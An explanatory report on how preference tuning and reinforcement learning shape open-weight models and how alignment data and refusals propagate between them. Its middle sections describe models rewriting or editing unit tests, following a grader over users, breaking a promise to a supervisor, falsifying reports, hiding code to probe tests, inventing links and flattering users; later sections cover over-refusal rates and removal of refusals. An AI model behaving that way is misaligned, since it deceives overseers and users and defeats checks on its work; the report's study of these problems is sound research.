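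How much the KL penalty limits the damage depends heavily on β. Suppose a coding problem is too hard for the model, and the only answer that passes the tests is one that rewrites them. The model starts with a one-in-a-million chance of writing that answer, which has a reward of 1, while every other answer has a reward of 0. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the model cheats about 2% of the time with β at 0.1 and 99.8% of the time with β at 0.05. With no penalty, the optimal model always gives the highest-scoring answer, which Raheja and Pochhi discuss as "preference collapse". Pan found that several large open-weight developers have removed the penalty. Real runs stop short of the optimum, and a model that tries a problem 64 times will almost never produce a one-in-a-million answer, but if it does, online training reinforces that answer.

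In offline DPO, the model learns from a fixed set of preference pairs and doesn't generate its own answers during training. If no pair contains an answer that rewrites the tests for a coding task, the loss never directly rewards doing so.

Offline tuning with DPO gives only limited protection, because the model can still learn a flawed reward. DPO uses the language model itself as the reward model, with β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) as an implicit reward. It learns this reward from the same preference pairs that would train a separate reward model, so the reward can be wrong in the same ways. If the preferred answers happen to be longer, either model can learn that longer is better.

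### Offline training can also go too far

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether offline training has its own form of overoptimisation. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three offline methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss reaches zero once the gap between two answers passes a set margin. For each method and model size, they tried seven values of β, because a lower β lets the model drift further from the reference model. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's summary to the one in the dataset, at four points during training and after a full pass over the data.

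Models that drifted further wrote better summaries up to a point, and worse ones beyond it. With the loosest settings, quality peaked after about a quarter of the data and then fell as the models kept drifting. The decline began within a single pass through the data, so repeated training on the same pairs can't explain it.

The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these results:

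$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here R is quality, d measures drift, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With the invented values a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, quality is 0.20 when the KL divergence is 1, peaks at 0.27 when the divergence is about 7.4, falls back to 0.20 at 25, and reaches zero at about 55. The exact formula is less certain than this rise and fall, because a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well.

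The smallest model drifted furthest under the same settings, and its quality began to fall almost immediately. IPO limited the drift better than DPO or SLiC, even though all three use the same fixed data, so the choice of offline loss matters here. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline in quality.

The usual training measures barely predicted the quality of the summaries. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking the pairs was closely related to quality. For IPO, accuracy was weakly related to quality, but only because larger models did better on both. A developer therefore has to generate answers and judge them to find out when to stop training. Manacá similarly had nearly perfect training measures but didn't refuse.

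Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the weakness seen in Xu and colleagues' three-answer example, where the loss didn't stop probability from moving to an answer outside the pair. When Rafailov's team trained a small network on a single preference between two paths through a tree of choices, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths that weren't in the data.

Overoptimisation in online RLHF moves the model towards answers that the reward model overrates. In offline training, the model can also drift towards answers that were never scored, so its writing may get worse without showing any pattern of reward hacking.

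These experiments used small models, mostly on one task, and a judge with its own biases. The team saw similar trends with Google's Gemma 2 2B and with Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The rise and fall that Tang and colleagues found, and the need to stop DPO early for Olmo 3, are also consistent with these trends.

### Length as a shortcut

Length is the best-known accidental cue. Rafailov and colleagues report that Park and others had found that DPO models' answers keep getting longer during training, while their quality stops improving after a certain point.

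Training can lower the DPO loss just by exploiting a difference in length, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Suppose the chosen answer has 500 tokens and the rejected one has 100. If training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01, the chosen answer gains 5 and the rejected one gains 1. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.4, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513 even though the model has learned nothing about why one answer was better.

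Rafailov and colleagues measured how well length alone predicted the implicit reward for answers that the models wrote to new prompts. Length was a much better predictor for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and a better predictor when a higher β kept the model closer to the reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to change, relies more on simple cues. If so, a developer who raises β to prevent overoptimisation may end up with a model that relies more on length.

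One remedy is to change the loss. Length-normalised DPO, which did best in the Tülu 3 comparison, divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. In the example, both answers then gain 0.01 per token, so the margin stays at zero and the shortcut no longer lowers the loss. But when Rafailov and colleagues tried a different length correction on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length was evidently not the only cue the model was exploiting.

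Another remedy is to change the preference pairs. For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute limited how much the two answers in a chat pair could differ in length. When both answers are about equally long, length can't predict which one is better. This remedy works only for cues that someone has thought to measure.

### Invented links and flattery

Goodfire studied the Olmo 3 preference data and found two cues that a developer would be less likely to look for. In one group of pairs, users asked for resources on sensitive topics. After DPO, the model added many more web links to its replies, especially on those topics. The researchers checked the links by hand and found that almost all were invented, although the change had first looked like an improvement.

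Suppose that, in pairs like the one about the girlfriend's phone, the chosen refusals gave web addresses for support services and the rejected ones didn't. The DPO loss wouldn't depend on whether the addresses in the model's own replies worked, because offline training doesn't use those replies. Online training would also miss broken addresses if the reward model didn't open links. A program that tried each address would find the broken ones, but the developer would have to anticipate the problem to add such a check.

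The other cue concerned flattery. Goodfire expected DPO to make the model flatter users more in general, but the usual tests showed roughly no change. Flattery increased only in particular contexts. For example, when a user wrote something about physics that sounded profound but made no sense, the model replied neutrally and factually before DPO but praised the user afterward.

Goodfire's repairs didn't fully remove either habit, so it expects to need other methods for the links, such as rewriting particular pairs. Both habits are loosely reward hacking, since the model learned what a helpful answer looks like to a rater. But it learned a pattern that was already in the data and could not probe the rater for weaknesses.

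### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Online training can produce a more general problem than a single hack, because a model could learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever its users or developers want. (A grader is any automatic process that scores answers, such as a checking program or a reward model.) Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests may have learned only that trick, while a reward-seeking model would look for whatever is rewarded by whichever grader it faces.

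Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking when the grader rewards good behaviour, because honest and reward-seeking models then act alike. The Apollo Research and OpenAI team therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and users who prefer double ones, while the other copy's described the reverse. If each copy uses the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model puts the grader ahead of users. The team avoided stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise that as a test.

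The measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

where p<sub>1</sub> is how often a copy shows the behaviour when it believes the grader rewards it, and p<sub>2</sub> is how often when it believes the other party prefers it.

The study mainly tested o3, a closed OpenAI reasoning model. The team took four versions from one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each version, covering three neutral coding habits and all six pairings of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and invented European laws. Over 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader more on average. Results changed comparatively little in pairings without the grader, such as users against leadership. The models had therefore become more sensitive to the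 grader in particular, rather than to whichever authority the documents described.

Another experiment was about honesty rather than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was then given a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
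|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. The 9% is more revealing because the model kept its word when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so its good behaviour depended on that belief. The pattern also appeared in a task where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports.

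The evidence is limited to one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding evaluations. Training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The run also didn't include safety training, so it can't show how the version of o3 that OpenAI released would behave.

### Two open-weight models that learned to edit tests

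Højmark and colleagues also tested two open-weight models that had learned to cheat during RLVR. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with unit tests, which run pieces of a program and check the results. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to modify the test files.

The team then gave the same invented documents to these models and the unmodified originals. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model used a certain way of building lists in Python when the grader supposedly rewarded it than when another party supposedly preferred it. The average covers three other parties: users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented laws.

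| Model | Grader against users: original → after RLVR | Average of three pairings: original → after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 29 → 83 | 33 → 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 → 7 | 2 → 15 |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, and the style of a list is unrelated to cheating. Training that rewarded one specific hack therefore made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to the grader in general. The much smaller effect on Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that the model had absorbed the training less. The documents also described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have less effect on a model from another company.

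This is the clearest evidence on open-weight models, but it comes from training that rewarded cheating, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary RLVR run leads to cheating. A developer could have prevented this hack by denying the models write access to the test files, but the models might then have found another.

The study also shows that a model can become reward-seeking without any online training. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues used SFT alone to train a version of gpt-oss-120b that tried to please its grader. They instructed the model to act on the grader's behalf, kept the transcripts in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning to remove the instruction, and trained on the result. In the comparison with users, this version had a gap of 81 percentage points on the same measure. Offline methods prevent a model from discovering reward-seeking by itself, but it can still learn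 the habit from training data that demonstrates it.

### Why reward-seeking might spread across tasks

A mathematical account of how traits spread in reinforcement learning borrows from evolutionary biology. The Price equation describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. When offspring simply inherit the trait, the change depends on the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this to language models, with reward in the place of reproductive success. For a group of G answers under GRPO, the corresponding quantity is

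$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,A)=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,(s_i-\bar s)$$

where A<sub>i</sub> is the advantage of answer i, s<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and s̄ is the average.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a coding task and gets rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. In the first three attempts, the model speculates about what the grader checks. The covariance between speculation and advantage is +0.25, so training makes speculation more common, even though one of those three attempts failed and speculation may not have helped the other two succeed.

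The paper first tested the idea on a very simple model trained with GRPO. The reward was the same in every run, and only a trait's starting frequency and its correlation with good answers varied. Traits that went along with reward became more common, those that went along with failure became rarer, and a trait that appeared in none of the answers stayed absent. Online training can therefore amplify a useless or harmful habit that merely accompanies success, but only if the habit already appears in some of the model's answers.

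Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, suggests why reward-seeking in particular might spread. It introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards.

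For example, suppose a run makes 1,000 updates. A trick that works in only one environment gets about 100 updates if the run covers 10 environments, but only about one if it covers 1,000. Reward-seeking could benefit from all 1,000 updates either way. In a toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that enough variety lets reward-seeking win even when it starts out very rare. Each time its starting probability falls tenfold, the variety needed for it to win rises by a roughly constant factor.

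The argument's weak point is its assumption that reward-seeking in one environment carries over to the others as a single habit. The results on gpt-oss-120b support that assumption, while those on Kimi K2.5 support it only weakly. The argument also suggests, though this is a guess, that developers who train a separate specialist for each domain might select for reward-seeking less than those who train on one large mixture of tasks.

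### Models that go through both kinds of training

The cues that DPO learns are in the dataset before training starts, so a developer can look for them then, and Goodfire's method could pick out many of them. But a trick that a model discovers during reinforcement learning may not exist until the model writes it, so a developer has to monitor the training run.

A model trained with DPO and then RLVR is exposed to the risks of both methods. DPO offers no obvious protection against reward hacking in the later stage, and it may teach the model some of the habits that reinforcement learning then amplifies. For example, if a model learns to add invented links during DPO, and a later reward model scores answers with links slightly higher, the habit could become more common. A checker for mathematics problems would probably neither strengthen nor weaken the habit much.

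The most direct test of such a model found no sign of reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, using the versions that the Allen Institute published from before and after RLVR. The result is encouraging for the Tülu and Olmo recipe, but it comes from a single project in a training course. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training settings many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean only that the method needs more adjustment.

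Even if the result is right, it doesn't show that DPO protected Olmo 3, because the comparison was between versions before and after RLVR, not between models with and without DPO. Olmo 3 is also much smaller than gpt-oss-120b, and its tasks may have offered fewer chances to cheat.

Comparing the cheating rates of released models can't settle the question either, because the models differ in far more than their training method. The rates are also hard to measure. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation by the research group METR, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts an action as cheating if the model goes outside the permitted scope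 of a task or breaks an explicit rule. It uses another language model to search the records for such actions, and treats its counts as lower bounds because that monitor can miss some.

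## How do alignment practices spread from one open model to the next?

Alignment practices spread because developers reuse one another's preference data, judge models, training code and finished weights. This reuse lets a small team do some alignment work in a few days on one or two GPUs. It also copies the same faults into many models. A team that adapts a model may never check whether the adapted model still refuses harmful requests in its new language or setting.

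### Four datasets and the models that reused them

In 2022, Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a set of English conversations in which people compared pairs of answers, partly for helpfulness and partly for harmlessness. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026) reports that the French telecoms company Orange used some of the helpfulness data for SFT in Wolof, the lingua franca of Senegal. Orange took about 65,000 examples from a Hugging Face collection that draws on HH-RLHF and translated them by machine. The collection did not include the harmlessness data.

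Later datasets have had similar careers.

| Dataset | What judged the answers | Some later uses |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | People | SFT for the Wolof models; tests of overoptimisation by Rafailov and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback, 2023 | GPT-4 | DPO for Zephyr-7B; part of Dolci |
| Tülu 3 data, 2024 | GPT-4o | Preference tuning for SmolLM3; mathematics and coding parts of Dolci |
| Dolci-Instruct-DPO, 2025 | Varies by source | DPO for Olmo 3 Instruct and for the Wolof models |

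Dolci, the Allen Institute's preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct, includes data from two earlier projects, so anyone who trains on it also trains on that older data. By Lecorvé and colleagues' count, 22,310 of its roughly 260,000 pairs come from UltraFeedback, and another 26,296 come from mathematics and coding sets made for Tülu 3.

Developers sometimes reuse only the prompts from a preference dataset, as Geng and colleagues did with the Tülu 3 data, so a familiar dataset name doesn't always mean that the old judgements were kept. This kind of reuse passes on the choice of topics, including any gaps, but not the earlier judge's opinion of the answers.

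Developers have a good reason to choose the Tülu 3 data. When Djuhera and colleagues ran DPO with five public datasets under identical settings, the Tülu 3 data did best on both models in their main comparison. On a Llama model, it raised the average score on 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 54.0, compared with 51.4 for UltraFeedback. But the benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction-following, and none measured refusals. A developer who chose the data based on these results would not have learned from them that Tülu 3's own safety scores fell after DPO.

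### Dolci and refusals in Wolof

Orange adapted five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It began with SFT on about 446,000 examples, roughly 90% of which contained Wolof. It then ran DPO on Dolci to restore general assistant skills that the language training had weakened. It finished the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models by averaging the weights of their original, SFT and DPO versions equally. The smallest model did worse after DPO, so Orange released its SFT version.

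The DPO stage took one to eight days on one or two GPUs. Orange could not have built a comparable preference dataset with so few resources, which is the best argument for sharing such data.

Dolci has 26,706 pairs about safety, or 10.3% of the total. Of these, 12,458 come from WildJailbreak, 12,014 from WildGuardMix and 2,234 from CoCoNot, a collection about requests that a model should decline. About 98% of Dolci's pairs are in English and none are in Wolof.

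Refusals in Wolof therefore depend on the model carrying over what it learned in other languages. Some carry-over is plausible, since the same model handles all of them. But Alibaba's original safety training can't have been much use in Wolof, because the unadapted 8-billion-parameter model barely understood the language. It scored 0.07 on Wolof comprehension, where random answers score 0, and the adapted version scored 0.33. Orange's SFT then taught the models to answer requests in Wolof, using translated instructions, summaries and dialogues, none of which came from a safety dataset. If someone asks in Wolof how to read a girlfriend's messages, the adapted model can understand the question and has been trained extensively to give helpful answers in that language, but it has had little or no training in declining.

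Orange ran four safety tests on the models, all in English. Only one measures refusals. The others test whether a model shows demographic bias, spots invented facts and recognises hateful text. Lecorvé and colleagues acknowledge that someone still needs to probe the models for harmful behaviour in Wolof. Such tests are feasible for languages with little data, since the earlier project on African languages measured a Hausa model's responses to both harmful and harmless requests.

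The combined score on the four English tests changed as follows.

| Model | Qwen3 as released | After Wolof SFT | After DPO on Dolci | Version Orange released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 8B | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 4B | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1.7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.6B | 0.30 | 0.22 | — | 0.22 |

DPO on Dolci hardly changed the score, although Goodfire found that the same data made other models comply more with harmful requests. The two results don't necessarily conflict. If the refusal score fell by nine points, as the Llama model's safety score did in Goodfire's study, and the four tests count equally, the combined score would drop by only about 0.02, which a small gain on another test could hide. The refusal test also comes from WildJailbreak, which supplied nearly half of Dolci's safety pairs, so it may overstate the safety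 of models trained on Dolci.

The rise after SFT is just as hard to interpret, because three of the four tests require a label in a set format, and the larger models may only have become better at giving one.

Orange is trying the models in customer service, where it aims to serve several million people. It has also published 222,000 of its Wolof instructions, which other developers can reuse in turn.

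### How a judge passes on its standards

When a model labels preference pairs, the criteria it uses can carry over to models trained on those pairs. Suppose GPT-4 compares two replies to the question about the girlfriend's phone, and its instructions mention accuracy and following the user's request but not harm. The reply that explains how to install the monitoring software is accurate and does what the user asked, so GPT-4 might reasonably rate it above the refusal. The next developer receives only the two replies and their ratings, and can't tell from them that the instructions left out harm.

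GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's answers on qualities such as instruction-following, truthfulness and honesty, but not harmlessness. GPT-4o's later ratings for Tülu 3 also left out harmlessness.

Comparing judges can show that they disagree, but not which of them is biased. The reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used to check existing labels isn't neutral, because its developers built it from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained it on other preference data. The team then used the reward model's scores to help select UltraMix, a dataset that is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 set and gives better results on general benchmarks. Anyone who trains on UltraMix inherits the original judges' choices, filtered partly by those scores.

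Safety classifiers have narrower standards that are easier to check. Meta's LlamaGuard-3, which labels text as safe or unsafe, has an elections category that covers only false information about how voting works. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety for Whom?* that this excludes targeted political manipulation. A developer who trained a model to satisfy LlamaGuard-3 would therefore not teach it to refuse requests for such manipulation, and a test scored by LlamaGuard-3 would not reveal the omission.

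WildGuard could cause a similar problem because developers use it at so many stages. The Allen Institute used it to score Tülu 3's refusals, and data from the same project is in Dolci. López-Ávila and colleagues used WildGuard both to choose refusals for training and to count refusals afterwards. If it misclassifies a vague, evasive answer as a refusal, training will encourage such answers and the test will count them as successes. Scoring the final model with a different classifier, or having people read a sample of its answers, would help catch this.

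In the Wolof project, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored free-form Wolof answers, including some from Gemini models, and might have favoured its own family. A separate blind comparison is reassuring, because twelve Wolof speakers also ranked the two Gemini models first, ahead of Orange's 8-billion-parameter model. Speakers who reviewed 450 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores accepted 95% of them, though seeing each score first may have made them more likely to agree. These checks covered the quality of answers, not refusals.

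### What training frameworks pass on

A training method spreads quickly once a popular framework includes it, because users can then switch it on with a setting. Pan traced how often new methods are added to seven open-source reinforcement learning frameworks, including TRL, veRL and NVIDIA's NeMo RL. Of 1,598 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that proposed a general training method, only 37 (2.3%) had a method included in at least one of the frameworks.

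The few new methods that succeed can spread within days. TRL added group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that limits changes to the probability of a whole answer instead of each token, three days after the GSPO paper appeared. Four more frameworks added it within a week of publication, and all seven frameworks now have it. But between the first and last of five quarterly groups of papers, the number of proposed methods grew from 72 to 386, while the number that a framework added within 180 days stayed between five and seven.

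The most widely adopted group, the 13 methods that Pan looked for in large developers' reports, includes no safety-specific methods. The figure of 37 can't show how safety methods fare in general, because Pan left out methods that serve a single application. For that reason, the count would probably exclude Beacon, the version of GRPO that Chen and colleagues designed for safety training.

Safety researchers may also be at a disadvantage because of the size of the models they train. Among 2025 papers, 41% of those whose methods a framework included involved training a model of at least 30 billion parameters, compared with 10% of the others, though this is only an association. Chen and colleagues tested Beacon on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Outright rejection seems to be rare, since maintainers publicly declined or redirected proposals for 12 of the 1,561 methods that no framework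 included, and most of the rest never came up in a framework's public discussions. A safety team that wants its method in a framework might do well to write the code and propose it.

Default settings may matter more for safety than the list of available methods, since many users don't change them. TRL sets the KL penalty to zero by default, so someone who runs GRPO with that setting has no explicit penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, which could help preserve its refusals or limit reward hacking. The default saves memory and time, but a user could adopt it without considering safety.

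Frameworks leave the most important choice, what to reward, to the user. The same GSPO code can train a model to solve equations or to decline harmful requests, so a lack of safety data is a bigger obstacle than the lack of a safety method.

### What happens to inherited refusals and values

A developer who starts from a released assistant inherits its refusals, but later training can weaken them. In the recent Wolof models, the smallest one's combined safety score, an indirect measure of refusals, fell from 0.30 to 0.22 after SFT, while the scores of the three largest rose. Bhalla and colleagues provide clearer evidence. They measured a rise in harmful responses after DPO, though this was a developer's own second stage rather than an outsider's fine-tuning.

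Orange's results on other skills show how easily inherited behaviour can change. After the Wolof SFT, the 8-billion-parameter model's tool-use score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, even though Orange had included about 42,000 English examples of tool use to preserve that skill. The models had begun to call tools when they didn't need any. The 8-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score also fell, from 0.63 to 0.40. DPO and averaging the model's weights with the original ones raised the instruction-following score to 0.57, but the tool-use score to only 0.46. A developer might recover lost refusals in the same way, but only after noticing the loss.

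A model's values can also shift from one training stage to the next. One test asked Olmo 3 7B Instruct 43,960 questions at each stage. Each question implicitly offered a choice between two of 265 values, such as developmental appropriateness or luxury. SFT moved the model towards values associated with caution, and DPO moved it part of the way back. Reinforcement learning changed the model's ranking of values much less. Developers who started from different checkpoints of the same model would therefore inherit different priorities.

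Part of this pattern reflects how often the models refuse requests. For some values, the test's example of a strongly supportive answer was a refusal, so a model that refused less would appear to hold those values less strongly. When the researchers rewrote the test to avoid refusals, the changes in values were still related to refusal, but less closely. Training Olmo on faulty code also lowered some safety-related values, although the examples were ordinary programming tasks. A developer could therefore weaken a model's caution with data that has no obvious connection to safety.

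Some people remove refusals on purpose. Thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions of advanced open models are available on Hugging Face, according to *Can open weight models ever be safe*, an article from the European think tank CFG. Removal is therefore common, but the count doesn't measure how many people use these versions or how much each model's behaviour changed.

Developers can also remove some refusals and keep others. Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) announced a version of an Alibaba model without its political refusals. The company reported that it had used no new training data, kept the standard safety limits and left the model's behaviour on other prompts unchanged. Many people would regard this as an improvement, because a refusal to discuss a government's conduct serves a different purpose from a refusal to help someone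 spy on a partner. A developer who builds on an existing model inherits both kinds of refusal unless someone removes one selectively.

### Scale AI's safety training for Nemotron

Outsiders can also add refusals to a released model. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, did this with two of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 models and published the results in *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026). The post gives the example of an analyst who uses a model on a closed network with no outside filter. The model itself has to decline dangerous requests while still answering ordinary ones.

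For the smaller model, Lightning, Scale began with SFT on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts from its own red team, a group that tries to provoke harmful behaviour. It then added examples of reasoning written by open-weight models and continued with DPO. The FORTRESS test has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. Lower scores are better on both parts.

| Lightning, reasoning before it answers | Risk score | Harmless requests refused |
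|---|---|---|
| As NVIDIA released it | 25.8 | 8.0% |
| After SFT | 20.8 | No increase |
| After all stages | 15.3 | 12.5% |

The later stages made Lightning more cautious, whereas DPO had made the Tülu and Olmo models less cautious. This fits the evidence that the direction of the change depends on the data, but it isn't a clean test of DPO because the later stages also included new reasoning examples. Lightning also refused about 22 more of the 500 harmless prompts. When it answered without reasoning first, its risk score fell from 56.4 to 38.1, which was still higher than the original model's score with reasoning.

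Scale used online reinforcement learning to stop the other model, Bolt, from sorting people by traits it had guessed. For example, an employer might ask it to rank job candidates and flag those who were probably born abroad. Scale wrote 260 such requests, each with a lawful version that left out the profiling, and trained Bolt with GSPO in NeMo RL. After training, Bolt declined 59% of the profiling requests, up from 8%, and still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions. It also declined 54% of requests in two areas absent from the training data, tenant screening and enforcement, so what it learned extended beyond the tasks it was trained on. Training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186.

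That is a large change for very little money, although the price excludes the cost of writing the data and the tests. Bolt still complied with about four in ten profiling requests. Scale sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in presenting the work as a success. It also wrote both the FORTRESS and profiling tests, so the better results may partly reflect a similar style in the training and test prompts. The post does report the extra refusals, which makes it more credible.

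### Multiverse Computing's narrower refusals

Multiverse Computing removed political refusals from one Alibaba model and later tried to add some to another, Qwen3-8B. López-Ávila and colleagues wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for propaganda or targeted political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election.

The team generated about 40,000 manipulative prompts and had Qwen3-8B write its own refusals, with an extra instruction to refuse. WildGuard checked each reply. After one attempt, 8,009 prompts (19.9%) still had no acceptable refusal. These may be the prompts where the model most needs training, but many projects would drop them. The team retried them with progressively stronger instructions, which left only 79 without an acceptable refusal.

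Training used a LoRA adapter on one GPU, without preference pairs or reinforcement learning. On harmful prompts, ordinary SFT raised the probability of the refusal. On harmless prompts, where the recipe included them, training penalized movement away from the original model:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

This penalty is the divergence from the RLHF objective with its two arguments swapped, so it averages over what the original model would have written. Suppose the original model starts its reply to a factual question about an election with an answer 98% of the time and with a refusal 2% of the time. If training raises the refusal rate to 10%, the penalty is about 0.05, and if it raises the rate to 50%, the penalty is about 0.60. The model can therefore become slightly more cautious without a large penalty, but it can't refuse half of all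 such questions without one.

Training on refusals alone made the model refuse far too broadly. Its refusal rate on manipulative political prompts rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and its average rate of unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2%, a problem that the rate of unsafe answers doesn't measure.

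Adding harmless examples reduced the damage, but the size of the reduction depended on which answers were used. In one comparison, the model refused 15.2% of XSTest prompts when trained with answers from an outside dataset, and 5.2% when trained with verified answers from Qwen3-8B itself. The two sets differed both in who wrote the answers and in whether anyone had checked them, so either or both could explain the lower refusal rate.

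The most direct remedy used pairs of prompts on the same subject, one requesting manipulation and the other something legitimate. Adding about 5,000 of the legitimate prompts cut refusals of similar held-out prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of their harmful counterparts fell much less, from 91.9% to 87.7%. These pairs are closer than preference pairs to what a model needs to learn about where to stop refusing, because they contrast two requests rather than two answers to the same request.

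These figures come from different training runs, so no single model achieved all of them. The evidence also covers only one topic and mostly one model. ThinkSafe, a general-purpose method, balanced broad safety against over-refusal better. Its reported average was 5.6% unsafe answers on the same three benchmarks, and it refused only 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Multiverse has an interest in showing that it can adjust a model's refusals to suit a customer. Its results only partly support this, but they show why customers should ask for both refusal rates.

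### Shared faults and shared repairs

Cheap methods and public data let many more groups do alignment work. Orange could adapt models for a language that large developers had mostly neglected, and Scale could correct a specific weakness for less than the price of a phone. Neither needed permission or help from the company that trained the original model.

The drawback of sharing preference data is that mistakes become correlated. Suppose ten developers each independently build a preference dataset that has a 10% chance of containing a certain fault. On average one model in ten will have the fault, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If the developers instead share one dataset with the same 10% chance, the average is unchanged, but the chance that all ten models have the fault rises to one in ten. Someone who finds a jailbreak for one model could then try it on the others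 with a good chance of success.

Sharing a dataset also makes fixing it more valuable. Goodfire found harmful preferences in Dolci because the pairs were public, and a corrected version would help everyone who trained on it afterwards. It would not change models already released. Orange trained all four of its larger models with DPO on Dolci, so it would have to repeat that stage and the averaging to benefit.

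Tracing a fault is becoming harder. Longpre and colleagues found that models that disclosed available training data accounted for 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 but only about 39% in 2025. These figures cover all kinds of models and training data, so they don't measure how many developers publish preference pairs. Part of the fall may reflect a change in what people download, since small text classifiers and similar tools dominated the earlier years.

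If only the last developer in a chain discloses its data, outsiders can't fully trace a model's behavior. Orange named Dolci as its preference data, so others can search it for pairs that might explain a bad answer from one of the Wolof models. But those models began as Qwen3, and Alibaba has not released the data it used to teach Qwen3 when to refuse. If a model stops refusing a request after Orange's training, outsiders can examine what Orange added, but not the examples that originally taught the model to refuse.
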